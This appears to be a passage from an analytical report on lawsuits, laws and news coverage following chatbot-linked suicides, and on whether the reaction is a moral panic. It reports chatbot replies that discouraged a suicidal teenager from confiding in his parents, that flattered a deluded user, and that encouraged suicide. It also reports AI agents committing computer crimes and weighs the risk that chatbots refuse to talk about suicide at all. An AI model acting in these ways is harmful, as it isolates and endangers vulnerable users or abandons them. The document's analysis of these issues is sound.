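- Texas sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 23 October. Smalley (2026), in *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*, reported that the state wants a court to bar minors from ChatGPT, make OpenAI get a court-appointed expert's approval for new models, and impose penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.
- California sued on 16 November, accusing the company of deceptive safety claims and of creating a public nuisance.
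- Oregon sued on 17 November for at least $2.035 billion, under its law against unfair trade practices.

Only some of this was a response to suicides. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*, describes California's suit as being about AI models that acted without proper safeguards. The October complaints also mention poor tax advice, children's data and AI agents that committed computer crimes. Some of the eight states also want limits on self-improving models, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

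The states' publicity makes stronger claims about cause than their legal case requires. In a press release, the Oregon Department of Justice stated as fact that conversations with ChatGPT had "precipitated youth suicides" (Duncan, 2026, *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI*). It also quoted the attorney general, Dan Rayfield, saying "commit suicide". The deception claim would be just as strong without either statement, and reporters who copied either would have broken the guidelines.

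### The gap in Britain's Online Safety Act

The United Kingdom already had a law, the Online Safety Act 2023, that requires companies to assess and reduce the risk that users will come across illegal material, including content that encourages suicide. Parliament wrote it for search engines and for "user-to-user" services, where people see what other people post, and a chatbot that does not search the web and that each person uses alone is neither of these.

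Ministers had said for some time that the Act covered chatbots. On 3 December 2025 Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee that her officials had found it did not cover all of them.

Two months later, Samaritans asked the government in *AI Chatbots* (2026) to say which chatbots fell outside the Act and why, and to extend the Act to all of them, including companions and characters, however they work. The charity also wanted guidance on chatbots from Ofcom, the regulator that enforces the Act, and faster action on small but risky platforms. Chai shows why small companies matter, since its team was tiny when the Belgian man died.

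Samaritans treated the technology as only part of the problem. It said long waits for National Health Service treatment were pushing people towards chatbots, and asked for a plan across government to shorten them. This is consistent with its advice to journalists against naming a single cause for a suicide.

On 8 December 2026, a year after Kendall's admission, the UK government opened a consultation on closing the gap that leaves some chatbots outside the Online Safety Act. The News International's *UK moves to bring standalone AI chatbots under Online Safety Act* (2026) reported that the proposals would let Ofcom enforce the rules on illegal content against chatbots, image and video generators and coding tools. The seven-week consultation runs until late January 2027.

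The proposals may also miss some of the worst replies in the reported cases. Encouraging suicide is a crime in Britain, so a rule about illegal content could cover a chatbot that did so. But it is probably legal to discourage a boy from talking to his parents or to tell a deluded man that he is thinking clearly. Samaritans also worries about dependence and about safeguards that weaken in long conversations. These are design faults, which are hard to find by looking for illegal sentences.

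### What the companies changed

Companies usually announced safety features soon after bad publicity or a lawsuit.

| Date | Change | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Chai added a notice directing users to help | Its founders had heard about the Belgian man's death, and reporters were testing the app |
| October 2024 | Character.AI announced suicide-prevention features | Megan Garcia sued on the same day |
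| September 2025 | OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT | The Raines had sued a month earlier, and the Senate hearing was two weeks before |
| October 2025 | OpenAI updated GPT-5's replies to people in distress | The Raines' suit was two months old |
| November 2025 | Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations | It had announced this the day after senators introduced the GUARD Act |
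| August 2026 | OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger safeguards and more parental controls | Florida had sued, and other states were investigating |

The order of events is consistent with pressure having caused the changes, but a few changes came too quickly to be simple reactions. Character.AI cannot have designed its features on the day Garcia sued. It may have known that the suit was coming, or it may have been working on the features since the boy's death eight months earlier. Companies also release updates constantly, so some would have followed a lawsuit by chance. Bloomberg Government reported that some chatbot companies had begun changing their policies to prepare for possible investigations, which is better evidence of the effect of pressure than the dates alone.

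The safety features that companies announce may not work. Motherboard found dangerous replies on Chai after the company added its notice. Oregon's lawyers say the safeguards in ChatGPT for Teens are easy to bypass, and that OpenAI often fails to confirm that a parent has agreed to a child's use (OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026)).

OpenAI responded to the October suits by saying that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that nearly nine in ten of those who use it do so for learning, information, skills or productivity (Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). These figures suggest that the typical teenager's use is unremarkable, but they give little information about the few who talk to it for hours every night. If one teenager in 100 used it for five hours a day and the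 rest for ten minutes, the average would still be about 13 minutes.

### Whether the coverage drove these measures

The technology website Built In says that a "recent string of teen suicides" raised alarms and that California passed SB 243 in response. The dates make this only partly plausible. AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, dates the proposal to 30 January 2025. Adam Raine was still alive then, and his parents did not sue until August, by which time New York had already passed its law. Coverage of his death cannot have prompted either law, though it may have helped SB 243 through its last weeks in the legislature.

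Sewell Setzer's death is a more likely influence on SB 243. The bill appeared three months after his mother's lawsuit made the news, and she campaigned for it with its author, state senator Steve Padilla. Legislators might still have acted without her, since they had spent years debating social media's effects on children, but they would have lacked a witness who could describe what a chatbot had written to her son.

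There is more direct evidence that private lawsuits and the coverage of them influenced the state suits. Iowa's lawyers cited the private suits in which parents blame ChatGPT for a child's death (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*). Rayfield told OPB that he was responding to incidents across the country and that no specific incident in Oregon had led him to sue. His office must have learned about those incidents from news reports, court papers or other officials. Private lawsuits and the coverage of them therefore influenced public policy, although repeating the parents' allegations in a state's complaint does not make them better supported.

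News coverage explains the timing less well. By October 2026 the public had known about Adam Raine for 14 months. Meta's settlement with nearly every state was more recent: in August it agreed to pay $18 billion and make its platforms safer for children. Many of the claims against OpenAI closely resemble those against Meta: that the company designed its product to keep children hooked, told parents it was safe and collected children's data without proper consent. States that had just won money with these arguments had an obvious reason to use them again.

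Politics had some influence too. Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, was in a close race for the Senate when he sued. Klibanoff noted in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (2026) that Elon Musk, whose company competes with OpenAI, was backing Paxton's campaign. Seven of the eight attorneys general who sued on 14 October were Republicans, according to Platformer's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). But the attorneys general of California and Oregon are Democrats, so party loyalty does not explain the suits as a whole, and a suit can have merit even if the politician who brought it had a selfish motive.

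Chatbots had also become common. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) reported that children were more likely than adults to use them, and that some people of all ages used them for companionship. Governments would probably have regulated a product used by most children eventually, even without a famous death. The coverage seems to have made suicide the leading argument for rules that also had other causes, and it may have led governments to adopt them sooner.

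### Measures that make sense without proof of cause

Some of these measures would be worthwhile even if no chatbot had ever contributed to a suicide. A company should not promise parents an alert that it does not send. Users would lose almost nothing from a rule against chatbot replies that encourage suicide or explain how to do it, because such replies serve no good purpose. Reporting requirements are easy to defend because nobody yet knows how large the risk is, and the counts that California dropped from SB 243 would have helped to measure it. Such counts would also fit Orben's advice that governments act early and then correct their decisions.

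Reminders that a chatbot is not human are also easy to add, but they may not do much. An average teenager, who uses a chatbot for 15 minutes a day, would take 12 days to reach the three hours of use that trigger a reminder, so only very heavy users would see one during a conversation. They are the right people to reach, but most already know they are talking to a machine.

Bans need much stronger evidence because they remove any benefits along with the harm. Texas wants to keep everyone under 18 off ChatGPT, including the large majority who, on OpenAI's figures, use it for learning and similar purposes. The case for banning only romantic companions for children is stronger because their benefits are probably smaller, and Samaritans supports that ban. But it would not have covered Adam Raine's conversations, which were with a general-purpose chatbot. Parental controls fall in between. They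 may alert parents who did not know their child was suicidal, but a teenager whose trouble is at home may stop confiding in anything that reports to his parents.

The most serious unintended effect would be a chatbot that refuses to talk about suicide at all. SB 243 could encourage this because it requires companies to report their protocols to "prohibit a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation or actions with the user". A cautious lawyer might take that to mean the chatbot should give a helpline number and end the conversation. The company would then record a referral, which would make its annual report look better.

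There is little evidence that such refusals do harm, but the Nigerian patients who felt worse after a chatbot seemed to reject them are a reason for concern. People with lived experience who advise Samaritans said that chatbots are private, always available and sometimes "better than nothing", especially at night. Some of these people would have nobody else to talk to if a chatbot stopped replying.

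Taking a chatbot away altogether could have a similar effect on a larger scale. Samaritans cites a survey in which 37% of British adults said they had used a chatbot to support their mental health, and it warns of psychological harm if a company suddenly removes a product people are attached to. It asked Ofcom to monitor the effects of withdrawal as well as dependence. Character.AI's decision to end open-ended conversations for minors would have been a good opportunity to study withdrawal, because it affected many teenagers on a known date.

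A better rule would forbid dangerous replies and require the chatbot to offer to connect users to a trained person without ending the conversation. Companies could then report how many users accepted, which would measure success better than counting how often a helpline appeared on the screen.

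## Is the coverage of AI-linked deaths a moral panic?

The alarm over Blue Whale meets all five of Goode and Ben-Yehuda's tests for a moral panic. The alarm over AI-linked deaths meets two of them, partly meets a third and has so far failed a fourth. Nobody can yet apply the fifth and most important test, disproportionality, to chatbots as a whole.

| Test | Blue Whale | AI-linked deaths |
|---|---|---|
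| Concern | Met. Police, schools and newspapers in many countries warned parents | Met. States passed laws, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing and at least 12 states sued OpenAI |
| Hostility | Met. The enemy was an adult "curator" who manipulated children | Partly met. People blame chatbots and the companies that make them, but the companies can defend themselves |
| Consensus | Met for a time, despite early critics in Russia | Met. Both main US parties want a law, though critics dispute how far chatbots are to blame |
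| Disproportionality | Met. Reports linked 130 or more deaths to the game, and nobody has proved one | Unsettled. Some claims go beyond the evidence, but nobody has measured the harm |
| Volatility | Met. The alarm in Russia peaked quickly and faded | Not met so far. The number of lawsuits was still rising in December 2026 |

Concern is the easiest criterion for a moral panic to meet, and it is poor evidence of whether a danger is real. About 83% of the Blue Whale videos that Khasawneh studied were meant as warnings, but many began with an unconfirmed number of deaths attributed to the game.

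The two alarms also differ in whom or what people blame. Cohen used the term "folk devil" for a type of person whom society treats as a visible reminder of how not to behave. For Blue Whale this was the curator, according to research by Ivanchenko described in ALMED's *The evil whale's frightening waves*. In the chatbot stories it is usually the software. Only eight of 61 articles in the study by Chung and colleagues mainly blamed the company or its design choices. Software doesn't fit the role well, because nobody can shame or imprison it. The companies don't fit well either. Cohen wrote that a successful moral panic needs a soft target with little power, and OpenAI has expensive lawyers and more than a billion users.

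Garland argues that near-unanimous public reactions have become rarer since the 1960s, partly because the people under attack can now answer back. Chatbot companies have answered, but they have seldom denied that there is a problem. Chung and colleagues recorded how the company responded in 60 articles: it announced safety updates in 27, changed a policy in nine, and denied or disputed the claims in only four. A safety update suggests that the company thought its safeguards needed work, though it is not an admission of fault.

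The alarm over Blue Whale was volatile within each country, although the story lasted longer worldwide. In Russia the alarm came in two short waves, whereas *Virtual Demons* (2026) describes an alarm in Turkey that peaked between 2016 and 2019. News organisations have covered chatbot deaths since March 2023, and coverage has grown. This sustained coverage is only weak evidence that the danger is real, because each new lawsuit or hearing gives reporters another story, and the scare over Dungeons & Dragons also lasted about twelve years.

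### Signs of exaggeration

Goode (2008) argued in *Moral Panics and Disproportionality* that people can often recognise an excessive reaction without measuring the harm exactly. His example was the alarm over LSD in the 1960s. In 1966 the head of a New Jersey drug commission called the drug a greater danger to the country than the Vietnam War. A 1967 study claiming that LSD damaged chromosomes received wide coverage, while a careful refutation in 1971 received much less.

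Goode lists several signs of disproportion, and Blue Whale shows nearly all of them. One is false horror stories, such as the Italian television programme that showed footage of adults and presented them as teenagers playing the game. Another is exaggerated language, such as a Russian governor's comparison of the game's organisers to Islamic State. A third is laws that set aside ordinary constitutional protections. Russia's new criminal provisions worried free-speech campaigners, and Global Voices' *Whale-Themed ‘Suicide Groups’ Present Opportunity for Internet Crackdown in Central Asia* (2017) reported that a court in Kazakhstan had banned "whale groups" at a prosecutor's request.

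The chatbot coverage shows some of the same signs. Many headlines were alarmist, and The Deep Dive presented chatbot replies from a test by reporters as advice given to the Belgian man. Goode also warns about campaigners who attach their own causes to an alarm. The states' complaints against OpenAI cover poor tax advice and computer crimes as well as harm to children. But the deaths in these stories happened, and most of the new laws require safety protocols and reminders, which are much milder than criminal penalties for speech.

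Most of these signs describe the reaction rather than the harm. People would use words such as "epidemic" during a real epidemic too. Goode's list can help show that a newspaper has exaggerated, but not that chatbots are safe.

### The case for calling it a panic

Freethink's essay on the Setzer lawsuit argues that a moral panic about chatbots has begun. It says that moral panics thrive on tragic anecdotes and that grieving parents understandably look for something to blame. It also says that research on chatbots and young people's mental health is too weak for firm conclusions, and objects that California's SB 243 relied on two studies that had not been peer-reviewed.

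The essay's other main argument is that the pattern is familiar. Besides the suits against Osbourne and Judas Priest, it lists one from 2002 against the makers of the online game EverQuest and one from 2021 against Netflix over *13 Reasons Why*. Such suits generally failed because free-speech law protected the work or because the families could not show that it had caused the death.

Freethink is right about anecdotes. A mother's grief makes people reluctant to question her explanation, as happened after Leah Betts died, but it does not make the explanation more accurate. Freethink's historical argument is less persuasive, because a suit that fails on free-speech grounds does not settle whether the product did harm. Freethink also states as fact that social media does not harm young people's mental health, but researchers still disagree about this.

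The argument about weak research partly undermines the essay's conclusion, because studies too poor to show that chatbots are dangerous are also too poor to show that people are overreacting. Freethink accepts that chatbots may cause real problems for some young people, but its headline still refers to "the birth of an AI moral panic". Goode noticed a similar inconsistency in two critics of his concept, who said that nobody could measure whether a fear was proportionate but also that the fear of LSD had been proportionate.

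The best suggestion in Freethink's essay is to decide in advance what evidence would show that chatbots harm young people, and to run studies large and careful enough to find it. That would make it harder for either side to change its standards after seeing the results. Freethink also concedes that the chatbot failed to alert anyone that a boy was thinking about suicide, which a lawyer might argue was negligent. But it warns that many users act out emotional crises in role-play, so a system that reported every dramatic scene would waste emergency workers' time.

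### The case against

The strongest reason to treat the chatbot stories differently from Blue Whale is that people can examine the product. *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (2026), a study of chatbots' language, uses conversations quoted in the lawsuits. It describes replies that discouraged Adam Raine from confiding in his mother and told another user that he did not have to answer his parents' messages. Lawyers chose these extracts, but OpenAI can produce the rest of the conversations and dispute their meaning. India's investigators, by contrast, could not connect Blue Whale to any of their cases.

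A company can also change what its chatbot writes, whereas Blue Whale had no website or app that anyone could update. The gap Cantor and colleagues found between apps and APIs suggests that safeguards make a large difference.

Whether a reaction is proportionate depends on what people demand. Even a small danger would justify a rule against chatbot replies that encourage suicide, but keeping every teenager off ChatGPT would require better evidence. Medical inspections in Russian schools were hard to justify when nobody had shown that the Blue Whale game existed.

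Truthdig's *Where's a Moral Panic When You Need One?* made a more forceful case for alarm the week the Raines sued. The essay jokes that a teenager in the 1980s had to buy a record and play it backwards to find a hidden message, whereas a chatbot will write to him directly. It argues that earlier panics were often cultural conflicts in which adults uneasy about working mothers or rebellious music said they were protecting children. Those changes also brought benefits, such as good childcare and good songs, but the essay finds almost no benefit in chatbots.

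The comparison with records is the best part of this argument, and it is consistent with the court's reasoning in the Osbourne case. The claim that chatbots are nearly useless was doubtful in 2025 and is wrong now that more than a billion people use them.

The Truthdig essay also moves from one boy's death to water use, electricity prices and the arrogance of billionaires. Garland regards this kind of leap as a mark of a moral panic. The complaints may be fair, but they are not evidence about suicide. The essay quotes Adam Raine's conversations and describes methods, so it could harm some readers even if its warning is right.

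### An inverted panic

In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) argue that the wider alarm about AI reverses the usual pattern of a moral panic. In Cohen's account, respectable people condemn a group of outsiders. Luccioni and LaCroix write that warnings of an AI catastrophe come mainly from the executives, scientists and investors of the companies that build AI. The target of the alarm is an imagined, all-powerful version of a commercial product rather than a marginalised group of people.

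They think the companies benefit from this fear. A company that says its technology could destroy civilisation is also telling investors how powerful the technology is. The fear also draws public attention away from present harms such as pollution and job losses, and strict licensing rules may keep out smaller competitors.

That explanation is plausible, but a warning can be profitable and still be sincere or correct. Luccioni and LaCroix also mention open letters signed by thousands of researchers and policymakers, and the signers probably weren't all trying to sell AI.

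Most of the argument does not apply to suicide. Parents, lawyers, journalists and state officials have spread the alarm about AI-linked suicides, while OpenAI has denied responsibility in court. A company gains nothing from a reputation for discouraging children from talking to their parents, though it might impress investors by calling its model dangerously intelligent. Large companies could still benefit from expensive safety rules, since OpenAI can afford age checks more easily than a small company such as Chai.

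The target also differs, because the families are suing over a particular product that people have used, not an imagined superintelligence. Luccioni and LaCroix treat these suits as an ordinary use of the law on products that kill people, and say that debates about AI's autonomy distract from the company's liability. This is their most useful point for journalists, because a headline about a "killer chatbot" casts the software as a murderer and leaves out the people who decided how to train and sell it.

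### When the label dismisses a real danger

Because no systematic monitoring data were available, *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 accounts from people who believed chatbots had harmed someone's mental health. The researchers said their study could not show how common such harm was or whether chatbots had caused it. According to *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026), up to one in eight American adolescents use chatbots for mental health support, so even a small increase in risk could affect many people.

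It is too early to call the whole reaction either a panic or a reasonable response, because nobody has measured the harm. Narrower claims are easier to judge. Oregon's Department of Justice went beyond the evidence when it stated as fact that ChatGPT had precipitated youth suicides, but a newspaper can say that chatbots sometimes give dangerous replies without doing so. Slačálek's view that science cannot judge at all whether a reaction is proportionate seems too strong, since researchers could show that the figure of 130 Blue Whale deaths had no sound basis.

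The label can also make people stop investigating. Garland points out that outsiders nearly always apply it, usually to express disbelief. He adds that sociologists who study such reactions have terms for overreaction and underreaction, but none for an appropriate response. Their sympathies also seem to partly influence which cases they choose. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, several experts on moral panics declined to use the term, although Garland thought the reaction fitted it. He believes they were mainly reluctant to sound sceptical about so many deaths.

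Cohen described three kinds of denial. People may say that nothing happened, that something happened but was not what it seems, or that it happened but was not so bad. A critic who calls the chatbot coverage a moral panic is usually making the second claim. The critic may be right, but a company with a dangerous product would also have a strong reason to make that claim.

Philip Jenkins, a sceptic who had written several books on moral panics, avoided this mistake. After a decade of arguing that other menaces were exaggerated, he set out to debunk the alarm about images of child abuse on the internet. He found instead that the problem was serious and neglected, and said so in a 2001 book.

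### A warning that proved right

In April 1993 a group of white youths murdered Stephen Lawrence, a black 18-year-old, in south London. His parents and others campaigned for six years, accusing the police of racism and incompetence, and the government eventually set up a judicial inquiry. In its February 1999 report, the inquiry largely agreed with them and found "institutional racism" in the police.

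According to Cohen, the *Daily Mail* and the *Daily Telegraph* then attacked the report, calling the idea of institutional racism exaggerated and saying it blamed a whole police force for the faults of a few people. Cohen joked that the newspapers' methods could have come from a manual on how to prevent a moral panic. He thought the case never became a full panic, partly because the police were too powerful to be folk devils.

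Even early on, others could check the campaigners' claim that the police had a known group of suspects and had failed to bring them to trial. Investigators could examine that failure without first deciding how racist Britain was. As people looked into it, they kept finding incompetence and racism, which strengthened the case against the police. The case that a Blue Whale game existed, by contrast, weakened as most of the charges against Budeikin collapsed and the curators whom researchers identified turned out to be children.

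The claim that chatbots can give dangerous replies has so far held up, as the Lawrence campaigners' claim did. Motherboard found such replies in 2023, and researchers were still finding them in other chatbots in 2026. The claim that chatbots have caused suicides has had no comparable test, because no jury has heard the evidence.

One case cannot prove a general rule, and the early signs that mattered are easy to pick out in hindsight. The newspapers blamed a few bad officers, and a similar argument is reasonable here, since a product with a billion users will sometimes fail badly even if it is usually safe. The Lawrence inquiry examined a powerful institution from outside, and discovery in the lawsuits against OpenAI may do something similar. Internal documents could show that the company knew about a dangerous fault and left it in place, or that it reasonably believed its safeguards worked.
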